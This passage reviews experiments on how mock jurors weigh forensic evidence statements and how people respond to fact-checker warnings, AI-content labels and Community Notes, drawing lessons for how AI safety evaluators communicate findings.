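Martire's team later compared remedies for the reversal, and Morrison and colleagues report the results. The reversal appeared in 64 percent of people who read only the verbal statement, 32 percent of those who also saw the whole scale with its numerical bands, and 38 percent of those who saw a mark on an unnumbered line. It appeared in 13 percent of those given only the number, though some of that 13 percent may not have been paying attention.

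This matters for the AI companies that added safeguards because they "could not rule out" that a model would help novices. None of these experiments used a safety report, and the firearms result shows only that "cannot exclude" leads to fewer guilty votes than stronger wording does, not that it makes people doubt the defendant's guilt more than hearing nothing would. But a skeptical legislator who expects a demonstration may well take "could not rule out" as a sign that the company looked hard and found little. An evaluator with weak but real evidence could prevent some of this misreading by printing the whole scale next to the grade and stating which conclusion the evidence supports.

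### Why large numbers shrink

When the stated ratio is very high, people give the evidence far less weight than the ratio calls for. This is partly reasonable, because an expert's ratio often covers only coincidence and leaves out swapped samples, contamination and fraud. If a juror thinks a laboratory would wrongly report a match for an innocent person 1 time in 100, a reported match is worth a ratio of about 100, whether the chance of coincidence is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. Laboratory error limits the ratio here just as bias limits it to 1/m in the model of a biased source.

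Forensic laboratories sometimes make serious errors. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the case of Adam Scott, a British man charged with a rape in Manchester in 2011 because his DNA matched a sample from the victim. Scott said he had been at home in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometers away, and his phone records supported this. He spent five months in custody before an investigation found that staff at the private laboratory had contaminated the sample with his DNA from an unrelated incident.

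Thompson and Newman tested whether this kind of doubt explains the shrinkage. They gave 541 people a case involving either DNA or a shoeprint, with the strength of the evidence expressed as a random-match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal phrase. They also asked each person how likely an innocent defendant was to be incriminated by coincidence, laboratory error or a frame-up, and used the answers to calculate how far the evidence should have shifted that person's belief in guilt. For DNA, people shifted about as far as their doubts implied, so those doubts can account for the weight they gave it. People who saw the shoeprint case shifted less than their doubts implied, so something else also held them back. Their votes responded to the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave a random-match probability.

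How researchers ask the question also affects the result. A person who must answer with a whole percentage between 1 and 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, however strong the evidence. Thompson and Newman also tried a 17-step scale from "impossible" to "certain", most of it in powers of ten. With that scale, answers about DNA came much closer to the mathematically correct ones. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people may have picked a position on the scale without thinking about the numbers beside it.

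Teaching people the arithmetic has done little so far. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, the expert gave a likelihood ratio of 25. The median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 for jurors given only that number, and between 4.1 and 5.4 for those also given a chart converting prior probabilities to posterior ones.

In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert who gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice comparison. Some participants also heard the expert explain what such a ratio means. All of them then judged whether the unidentified speaker was the suspect. Seven of the 232 participants who heard the explanation (3 percent) updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (0.7 percent). These counts exclude apparent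 successes by people who began at even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy and correct reasoning give the same answer from that starting point. Thirteen percent of those who heard the explanation committed the fallacy, compared with 17 percent of those who did not. Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence that explaining helps.

The expert's example used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case, and began from even odds, which may have encouraged the fallacy it was meant to prevent. A better explanation might help more, but 97 percent of listeners failed to update correctly after hearing this one, so an AI evaluator shouldn't count on a methods appendix to make readers understand a number.

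Morrison and colleagues conclude from their 17 papers that nobody yet knows the best format. Numbers protect against the weak evidence effect. Verbal phrases appeared to protect against the prosecutor's fallacy, but that may be an artifact. When Thompson and Newman showed people fallacious readings of the testimony, 86 percent of those who had seen likelihood ratios accepted at least one, compared with 26 percent of those who had seen verbal phrases. The fallacious readings contained numbers, so they looked more like the numerical testimony, and some people may have agreed without noticing the difference. Two studies looked for the fallacy in people's own estimates and found it in between 2 and 17 percent of them. Morrison and colleagues recommend that future research focus on numerical ratios, possibly with words added, since the words have no definite meaning by themselves.

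### What a track record adds

An expert can report how often examiners get similar cases right, rather than grade a single piece of evidence. In a 2011 test that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners correctly matched 409 of 444 pairs of prints from the same source and wrongly matched 3 of 444 pairs from different sources. A reported match is therefore about 136 times as likely when the prints share a source as when they don't. A juror could calculate that ratio from the table of results, but could also read the table simply as "3 mistakes in 444".

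Ribeiro and colleagues compared this approach with bare likelihood ratios. Some participants read that examiners had been right on 50, 63, 75, 88 or 99 of 100 matching pairs, and equally often on 100 non-matching pairs. Others read one of the five ratios mentioned earlier. People responded more to differences in the examiners' performance than to differences in the ratio, even though the performance figures correspond to ratios from only 1 to 99, while the stated ratios ran from 5 to 550,000. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because an examiner who is right half the time is plainly guessing, and no stated ratio was as obviously worthless. In a second experiment, 499 people received both kinds of information and tended to disregard the likelihood ratio. The researchers had not predicted this, but it is reasonable if human error is much more common than coincidental matches.

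Whether disclosing errors hurts an expert depends on how much people already trusted the method. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, had 897 people read about a convenience-store robbery in which either a fingerprint or a voice comparison linked the defendant to the crime. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint. Telling jurors about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote in the fingerprint case to about a third of what they were (an odds ratio of 0.32). If half the jurors would otherwise have convicted, about a quarter would after learning the error rate. Disclosing error rates did not reduce guilty votes in the voice case.

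Jurors who already expect errors learn little from hearing about them. A juror who assumed that examiners wrongly declare a match 1 time in 10,000, and then hears that the figure is 1 in 100, should lower the maximum likelihood ratio for a match from 10,000 to 100. A juror who had assumed 1 in 5 should give the match more weight after hearing the same figure. Mock jurors did not give the voice comparison more weight after hearing its error rate, so the experiment supports only half of this account. It is also possible that so few of them were willing to convict on a voice comparison that hearing the error rate could not lower the number much.

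Error rates don't always weaken fingerprint evidence either. According to CSAFE (2020), a US research center on forensic statistics, they did not reduce guilty votes when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio instead of a flat identification. Perhaps jurors had already inferred from the ratio that the method was fallible. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes an experiment by Nicholas Schweitzer in which an expert's concession of possible errors lowered the value of bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint analysis *more* credible. Schweitzer's jurors watched a video and heard the concession from the expert, whereas Garrett and colleagues used written testimony and put the error rates in the judge's instructions. A witness who volunteers a weakness may seem honest, an effect that a judge's instructions can't produce. However, Garrett and Mitchell had found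 that jurors gave fingerprint testimony less weight when the examiner admitted possible error, although the reduction was smaller if the examiner also described the method. Disclosure seems more likely to hurt a trusted method than a distrusted one, but the result depends on who discloses and how.

This is mildly good news for an AI evaluator whom the audience already distrusts, because it has less reputation to lose by publishing an error rate than a fingerprint laboratory does.

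### Scores for individual examiners

Laboratories can measure an examiner's accuracy with a *proficiency test*, a set of cases whose right answers are known. In a *blind* proficiency test, the examiner doesn't know that a case is a test. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, gave a representative sample of American adults a case with an examiner of high, medium, low or very low proficiency. Shim, in *Perceived Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence*, reanalyzes what appear to be the same data and puts the sample at more than 1,450 people. The mock jurors gave less weight to examiners with worse scores, which in turn affected their judgments of guilt.

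The type of error an examiner made did not affect jurors' judgments, though it should have. Suppose two examiners each get 10 of 200 test pairs wrong, and half of the pairs are true matches. The first wrongly declares 10 matches and misses none, so a match from that examiner has a likelihood ratio of 10. The second misses 10 true matches but never declares a false one, so a match from that examiner is close to conclusive. Both are 95 percent accurate, and jurors would treat them alike. An AI evaluator who advertises "95 percent accuracy" can mislead people in the same way. They need the false-alarm rate to judge a warning and the share of real dangers the test missed to judge an all-clear.

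Mock jurors who heard nothing about the examiner's proficiency gave the testimony about as much weight as those who heard that the examiner was highly proficient. Buyers in Milgrom's model, who assume the worst about a salesman who withholds information, would have given it less weight. Jurors give fingerprint examiners the benefit of the doubt because most people already think fingerprinting is reliable. An AI evaluator would be rash to rely on similar generosity.

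Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, ran two experiments with 1,398 and 1,420 mock jurors. An examiner testified about a bite mark or a fingerprint and either reported no mistakes on blind tests in the past year, reported six, claimed high proficiency without proof, or didn't mention proficiency. In the first experiment, reporting six mistakes lowered the conviction rate compared with not mentioning proficiency, but reporting a perfect record did not raise it. In the second, a defense lawyer cross-examined some of the examiners. Cross-examination reduced guilty votes when the examiner had reported six mistakes. The examiner with a perfect record won more convictions than the others and, as CSAFE put it, "withstood cross-examination better".

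In CSAFE's *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020), 65 percent of mock jurors in the first experiment and 71 percent in the second still voted to convict when the examiner had made six mistakes. The scores changed jurors' opinions of the examiner but not of the method, so a good record may do little for a field that people distrust as a whole. CSAFE warns that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only good scores, and jurors who assume an examiner is competent when no score is disclosed would have difficulty noticing.

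The second experiment is more relevant to AI, because a company or evaluator that announces a dangerous capability can expect someone to attack the finding. In the experiment, a good record made a difference when the finding was attacked. An evaluator could build such a record by examining models whose abilities another team has already established, without knowing which models those are, and publishing the misses along with the hits.

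Credentials may be easier to acquire than a record of that kind, and jurors respond to them more readily. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016) varied the examiner's experience, the sophistication of the technology and whether anyone had scientifically tested the method. Experience consistently made the evidence seem stronger, and sophisticated technology made no difference. Scientific testing made the evidence seem stronger in an online experiment, but not in a more realistic one with a videotaped trial and group deliberation. The researchers note that experience predicts accuracy poorly. If readers of safety reports think the same way, a famous laboratory with an untested method could be more persuasive than an obscure one that has tested its method.

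### When someone challenges the expert

Cross-examination, which is meant to expose weak evidence, often has no measurable effect on mock jurors. It made no difference in the firearms experiment or the one in *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. It seems to work better when the lawyer has a damaging fact about the particular expert, such as six mistakes in a year. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (2019), jurors found a bite-mark expert less credible and convicted less often after the expert admitted relying on subjective judgment, or after admitting having seen irrelevant case information that could have biased the comparison. The paper suggests that experts can protect themselves by working under procedures that keep such information from them. An AI evaluator could likewise keep the people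 who grade a model's answers from knowing which company built it or what result the client expects.

An opposing expert can discredit a forensic finding more effectively than a lawyer can. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors read one of five versions of a trial, some of which included a rebuttal to the prosecution's fingerprint expert. The rebuttal expert criticized the method, called the comparison inconclusive or testified that the print was not the defendant's. When the rebuttal excluded the defendant, only 32 percent of jurors voted to convict, according to CSAFE (2025). The study's title describes the result as a draw because the rebuttal could cancel out the prosecution's evidence. The jurors could not examine the prints themselves, so a mistaken rebuttal might have persuaded them as well as a correct one. A developer's rival could exploit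 this by hiring an expert to dispute a sound finding.

### From jurors to skeptics

Most of these participants decided alone, without the deliberation that real juries go through. In the realistic experiment by Koehler and colleagues, deliberation barely changed average opinions of the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* reports that it did change the votes of nearly one juror in five, almost always from guilty to not guilty. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, jurors at first paid little attention to the possibility that evidence could clear the defendant, but gave it more weight after deliberating. A committee discussing an AI evaluator's report may likewise notice a gap that its members missed when reading alone.

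A mock juror's vote has no real consequences for a defendant, so someone who convicts on a fictional fingerprint might hesitate over a real one. A legislator whose vote would cost an industry money also has strong reasons to look for flaws in the evidence. The direction of an effect, such as a bad record lowering trust, seems more likely to carry over to real decisions than its size.

The widest gap concerns motive, because none of the experiments described here varied what the expert stood to gain from the conclusion, which is what many critics of AI companies care about most. Participants' doubts about shoeprints and voice comparison were doubts about the method. The video experiment by Thompson and colleagues comes closest. They asked participants whether the expert seemed qualified, credible, trustworthy and unbiased, and whether the methods were valid. People who rated the testimony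 higher also gave the likelihood ratio more weight. This correlation fits the idea that jurors discount a number according to what they think of the person giving it, but the ratings may instead have followed from the conclusion people had already reached.

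## Experiments on warning labels and AI-content labels

Unlike the mock-jury studies, labeling experiments include many participants who distrust the people issuing the verdict. The largest body of evidence comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which pooled 21 online experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants saw a mix of true and false headlines presented as social media posts. A randomly chosen group saw a fact-checker's warning, similar to Facebook's, on most of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings. In 10 experiments, participants rated how accurate each headline was, and in the other 11 they rated how likely they would be to share it.

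The warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9 percent and willingness to share by 16.7 percent. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that the warnings worked even for the quarter of participants with the least trust in fact-checkers, and that Rand saw "no evidence of any backfire effect". This fits the model of a biased source, in which suspicion weakens the effect of a verdict but never reverses it.

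*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) describes how researchers first measured distrust of fact-checkers by asking 1,000 people eight questions, such as how often they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats, and the gap was wider for Republicans who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills. A lack of knowledge that more education would cure therefore doesn't fully explain their distrust.

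The warnings in these experiments appeared only on false headlines, so the experiments didn't test whether a warning on a true headline would have been just as persuasive. Readers also lose very little by accepting that a headline is false, so distrust could do more damage when people have more to lose by accepting a verdict, as a legislator or a rival company does.

### Why distrustful people still respond

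Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why people heed warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. One is that the distrust is partly insincere. Republican leaders criticize fact-checkers, and their supporters may repeat the criticism in a survey without fully believing it. But people's answers to the eight questions predicted whether they chose to see warning labels in a later task, so at least some of the distrust is real.

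People may also trust fact-checkers' skill while distrusting their choice of targets. Someone who thinks fact-checkers examine mostly Republican claims can still believe that the claims they call false are false. Such a person thinks the source is unfair but assigns a low value to *m*, the probability that it would have announced the same verdict whatever it found. Researchers who ask whether fact-checkers are fair will count this person as distrustful, even though the distrust gives the person little reason to reject any particular label.

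Distrust cut the reduction in belief by more than half, but the reduction in sharing by only about a third. Martel's earlier analysis of the experiments, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, found that distrust weakened the effect on belief but found no evidence that it weakened the effect on sharing. Fear for one's reputation could explain the difference, since a person who rejects a label may still hesitate to share a post that their friends will see marked as false. Reputation is a less plausible reason for the change in belief, because participants rated accuracy in an online survey that their friends would never see.

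Finally, a warning may work simply by prompting people to look harder at a headline and notice for themselves that it is dubious. *From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt of this kind alongside other measures. In the experiment, 1,004 Americans saw 18 posts, half of them false, in simulations of TikTok, Telegram or X. Some participants had to rate the accuracy of each false post before moving on, without being told whether it was true. Others saw a professional fact-check, a note from other users, or a list of suspicious features such as dramatic music and conspiratorial hashtags. Fact-checks and lists of features lowered belief in the false posts, and user notes did so to a lesser extent, but the prompt alone did not work. This counts somewhat against the idea that warnings work only by making people think. The test was weak, however, because everyone,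 including the control group, rated the accuracy of every post anyway, so the prompt added little.

### Who issues the warning

If distrust of fact-checkers weakens their warnings, a platform might do better to have someone else issue them. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared four sources of warnings among 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Each participant saw eight posts, four of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried either no warning or one from fact-checkers, the platform, other users or an AI tool. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in April 2025 with 1,018 people in the Netherlands, using ten fake photographs created with Grok, including one of the Frisian Islands under water and one of refugees pitching tents in a public park. All the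 labels stated that the photo was made with AI and that the post was misleading, and only the named source differed.

The table gives some effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. A decrease of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average person from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 42nd percentile.

| Source of the warning | Horne: drop in trust in false posts (scale from −1 to 1) | Horne: drop among people who distrust news organizations (standard deviations) | Weikmann and colleagues: belief in the false claim (scale from 1 to 7) |
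| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tool | 0.160 | 0.47 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.127 | 0.21 | 2.76 |
| Other users | 0.117 | 0.20 | 2.69 |
| Platform | 0.108 | Not significant | Not tested |
| No warning | – | – | 3.07 |

In Horne's full sample, warnings from all four sources reduced trust in false posts, and the differences between sources were too small to be reliable. The source mattered more among participants who distrusted news organizations. For this group, an AI tool's warning had more than twice the effect of one from fact-checkers or other users, and the platform's own warning had no significant effect. Participants who trusted news organizations responded about equally to all four.

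People who think that journalists and platforms have a political agenda may assume that software has none. That would lower *m* for the AI tool and explain why its advantage appeared only among the distrustful. But in Weikmann and colleagues' study, the AI label worked no better on participants who rated AI as highly objective, neutral, accurate and fair. Horne also ran the experiment in May 2023, before most people had much experience with AI detectors and their mistakes, so the advantage may not have lasted.

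Earlier studies ranked the sources differently. Yaqub and colleagues (2020), whose results Horne summarizes, found that fact-checkers' warnings discouraged sharing the most and AI warnings the least. In an experiment by Jia and colleagues (2022) on false posts about COVID-19, which Weikmann and colleagues describe, the source made no difference to liberals. For conservatives, an algorithm's label worked especially well on falsehoods that suited their politics. The audience's existing suspicions seem to matter more than the source's general prestige, but an evaluator can't conclude from these studies that any one kind of source is best.

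None of the three labels in the Dutch experiment had a statistically significant effect overall. But belief was lower with every label than without one, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and an effect that small is easy to miss with about 250 people per group. In one clear exception, notes attributed to other users on the immigration images reduced belief in the false claims from 3.31 to 2.56. These notes also lowered the images' credibility more among people with strong anti-immigration views and people who distrusted fact-checkers. Such people may see other users as more like themselves than professional fact-checkers are. However, the same notes had no such effect on the climate images, and the experiment tested many combinations of topic, label and attitude, so some apparent exceptions could be due to chance.

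### Process labels and harm labels

A fact-checker's warning concerns whether a claim is true, while the label "AI-generated" tells readers how a picture or text was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call the second kind a *process label* and use *harm label* for a warning that content may mislead. How content was made doesn't determine whether it misleads, since an AI-generated illustration may accompany a true story and a genuine photograph may carry a false caption.

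Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of label in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading, such as one suggesting that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants reported how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task to take their minds off the label, and then rated how much they believed the claim.

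In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false", although the difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could have been due to chance. The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on willingness to share (0.04 standard deviations, not significant), whereas the other labels reduced it. The second experiment compared labels that said only that the image was AI-generated or digitally altered, labels that said only that it could mislead people, and labels that said both. A label that combined "AI-generated" with the warning reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, one of the larger effects, but the two messages did not strengthen each other. The "AI-generated" label alone again did not change sharing.

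Participants drew conclusions about truth from the process label even though it gave no direct information about truth. On average, they reported that every label, including "AI-generated", helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true or false. The inference was correct in this experiment because all the images were misleading. Platforms that label every AI image will invite the same inference about harmless or accurate posts.

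Like a process label, an evaluator's statement that a model can perform a dangerous task describes a fact and leaves readers to work out what should follow. If readers of a safety report respond as people did to these images, adding an explicit statement of the likely harm may change their behavior more than repeating the technical finding. None of the experiments here tested this with a safety report.

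### Accepting a label without acting on it

People can fully accept a label and still be persuaded by the content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told a third nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy before and after reading.

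Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference between the AI-labeled and unlabeled groups was 0.11 points. The 95 percent confidence interval, from −1.73 to 1.96, rules out a large effect but not a small one. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants, however, found the message less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

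This result is easier to understand given that an AI label casts more doubt on a photograph than on a policy argument. A photograph is evidence because a camera was present at the event, so learning that software made the picture removes most of its value, whereas readers can still weigh the reasons in an argument, whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views and wrote the messages in a factual style. They suspect that an AI label might weaken messages in a more personal style more. The comparison with the unlabeled group is also less stark than it looks, since 31 percent of that group already thought an AI had written the message.

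The label can affect judgments of accuracy even when it doesn't change opinions. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. The survey firm drew the sample at random from postal addresses, so the results should represent the British public better than those from volunteer panels. For half the participants, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

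The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range. It also reduced participants' interest in learning more about the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it or their general concern about online misinformation. The label came at the end, so participants read the arguments before learning who wrote them, which may have limited its influence.

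Half the sample had first read a short description of what generative AI can do. The researchers expected the description to make the label more damaging, but the label reduced perceived accuracy less in that group. Perhaps people find a label less alarming once they know how common AI-written text is. If so, the label's effect could shrink as the public becomes more familiar with AI, and experiments from 2023 and 2024 may overstate how much an AI label affects trust today.

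For a label to change what a person does, they have to notice it, believe it, decide what it implies about the claim, and care enough to act differently. About 90 percent of the people in Horne's labeled groups remembered seeing warnings, but on average they correctly recalled only 60 percent of the headlines that had carried one. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone believed the label, but it gave them little reason to reject the argument. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label on misleading images lowered belief in the claim but not the intention to share the post. Hartwig and colleagues found that fact-checks also made false posts seem less accurate without significantly reducing intentions to share them.

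People share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement, so a change in belief may not change what they share. A simpler explanation for some of the weak results on sharing is that few people wanted to share the false posts even without a warning. In Horne's experiment, people who saw no warnings gave an average sharing score of −3.26 on a scale with a minimum of −4, which left little room for a warning to lower it. All these experiments also measured stated intentions, which may differ from what people do in a real feed.

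A survey showing that most legislators accept an AI safety verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict will change their votes. Judged by acceptance alone, the AI label in the Gallegos experiment would have seemed almost completely successful.

### What a missing label implies

Labels also affect how people judge unlabeled posts. When some false posts carry warnings, readers may assume that somebody has checked the others and found them true. Pennycook and colleagues named this the *implied truth effect*. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, quotes their explanation that a missing warning may mean either that a headline passed a check or that nobody has checked it. They concluded that warnings on blatant falsehoods can make subtler ones seem more accurate.

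Some extra trust in unlabeled posts is reasonable, but the right amount depends on the share of false posts that fact-checkers label, which readers seldom know. Suppose half of all posts on a topic are false, and fact-checkers never put a warning on a true one. If they label 60 percent of the false posts, an unlabeled post has only a 29 percent chance of being false. If they label 2 percent, the chance is still 49.5 percent, and a reader who feels reassured by the missing warning is making a mistake.

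AI-content labels create another problem, because even a perfect system would leave a genuine photograph with a false caption unlabeled. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed posts combining true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images to 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. A control group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

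| Claim and image | How labeling changed correct judgments |
| --- | --- |
| False claim, AI image | More people recognized it as false |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people recognized it as true |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer people recognized it as false |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Neither inference was justified in this experiment, because AI images accompanied true claims as often as false ones. The label had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was not evidence either way. On a real platform, AI images might accompany false claims more often than genuine photographs do, and the inferences would then have some basis.

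The researchers also calculated *sensitivity*, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, with 0 meaning guessing. It was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it is in the wrong direction for a policy that legislators hope will protect people from deception. The gain on false claims with AI images was also small. People correctly judged 84.9 percent of those posts with a label and 82.1 percent without one.

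These results suggest that people used the AI label as a shortcut for judging claims, not just as a reminder to think about accuracy. A reminder alone should have improved judgments of every post, or at least every labeled post, but people became worse at recognizing true claims with labeled images. A fact-checker's label offers an even easier shortcut because it gives a direct verdict on the claim.

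Warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people doubt true information as well as false. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports that a banner warning about the reputation of sources lowered the trustworthiness rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. Google's own banner, which stated only that results were changing quickly, had no effect.

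This general suspicion works against the implied truth effect, so a labeling program might make unlabeled posts either more or less credible. A warning on one post suggests that somebody has checked the others, while a banner over a whole page doesn't show which items are sound. The wording and placement of a warning may determine which effect is stronger, though few of these experiments compared the two directly. An evaluator that publishes warnings about some AI models but not others faces the same uncertainty. Listing which models it tested and which it didn't would at least keep readers from assuming that an untested model is safe.

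### Labels that make mistakes or give reasons

Most labeling experiments use labels that are always right, although real labels are sometimes wrong. Hartwig and colleagues gave some participants flawed versions of the fact-checks, user notes and lists of suspicious features. Three of the nine false posts had no warning, and two of the nine true posts had one by mistake. With these errors, the measures no longer had a significant effect on how accurate participants thought the false posts were.

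A rational reader would have discounted these labels without ignoring them. A warning appeared on six of nine false posts and two of nine true ones, a likelihood ratio of 3, so seeing one should raise a reader's belief that a post is false from 50 to 75 percent. Some of the effect was lost because three false posts had no warning. This alone would have shrunk the average effect across all nine by a third, even if nobody had lost trust in the labels. The groups were also small, with about 33 people for each combination of measure, platform and error condition, so the study could have missed a weak remaining effect.

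Höltervennhoff and colleagues found more resilience. People kept relying on AI labels when some of the labels were wrong. This may be because the errors were harder to spot. Readers may already know that a claim marked false is true, but few can tell by eye whether a convincing image is AI-generated. If so, people lose trust in a labeler when they notice its mistakes but continue to be misled by the ones they miss.

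Neither experiment shows what happens when a labeler admits in advance that its tool can err. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) comes closer, with a simulated social media feed that displays a detector's confidence and measured accuracy. Posts can also show the creator's account of which parts of an image involved AI, and why. The detector was 75 percent accurate overall, but it was much better at catching fully generated images than partly edited ones. It flagged 73 of 100 fully generated images and 3 of 100 real ones, compared with 35 of 100 partly edited images and 6 of their 100 unedited originals. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 24 for full generation and 6 for partial editing. If an image had a 50 percent chance of having been partly edited, the absence of a flag would lower that chance only to 41 percent.

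Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts in the feed about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Twelve of them believed that the system could accurately identify AI content. One viewer didn't understand how the detector worked but remarked, "It does appear very confident though," which suggests that a confidence score can impress people who don't know what it is based on. Another asked what would happen if the system marked a real image as fake. The study can't show whether disclosing the accuracy figures made viewers more or less trusting, because it had so few viewers and no comparison group that saw the flags without those figures. Testing that would require showing the same flags to two large groups and telling only one of them the false-alarm rate.

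The viewers distinguished an honest disclosure from a trustworthy image. They rated a generated picture of a world leader, which its creator had openly declared, 3.53 out of 5 for comfort with the disclosure but only 1.73 for trust in the image. This is sensible, since disclosing that a picture is fabricated doesn't make the event real. The ratings also imply that a company's openness about its testing may improve its reputation without making any particular finding more believable.

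People seem to trust a label more when it gives reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated notes that explained why a post was misleading at 0.63 for trust on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for unexplained flags from experts and 0.57 for unexplained flags from other users. The gain is modest, and more detail can also have drawbacks. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures about a news outlet's use of AI led readers to check sources more often but trust the outlet less, even though they had said they wanted the detail. Hartwig and colleagues found that people considered fact-checks, user notes and lists of suspicious features more helpful than a bare prompt, but also more annoying.

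Reasons may help most when readers know how to use them. *Helping users to assess content online technical paper*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes an experiment that combined labels with a quiz in which participants judged posts and immediately learned whether they were right. Labels and tools of this kind helped people identify false content more when combined than when used alone.

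## Labels and detector verdicts in everyday use

People in a labeling experiment look at the posts researchers give them and answer questions, while people on a real social network can scroll past a label, dispute it or delete the labeled post. A student flagged for cheating by detection software can appeal, and a politician can exploit doubts about detection by calling a genuine recording fake.

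Most of the field data on labels comes from Community Notes, a system that lets users of X, formerly Twitter, correct one another's posts. Twitter started it as a pilot in January 2021. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems, and Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States.

### How a note gets published

The X team that runs Community Notes explains how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A volunteer contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary users see the note only if an algorithm finds that contributors who normally disagree with each other consider it helpful. In practice, that takes at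 least ten ratings.

The algorithm tries to predict every rating from a few numbers:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without direct information about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting number closely tracks whether the rater leans left or right.

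Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Eighty left-leaning raters call a note helpful and 20 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. A majority vote would publish the note. The algorithm can explain all 100 ratings by giving the note a slant of −0.5, so its helpfulness score stays at 0 and the note stays hidden. If both groups had called the note helpful, slant could not explain the ratings, and the helpfulness score would rise to 0.5. The threshold for publication is about 0.4. (The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.)

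This rule should lower *m*, the probability a reader assigns to the source announcing the same verdict whatever the facts. A Republican may think that Democrats would call any Republican post misleading, but a published note also needed support from people who usually rate as Republicans do. A suspicious listener has reason to value this agreement between opposed parties. The rule doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides share, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. Published notes still seem to be accurate on at least one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

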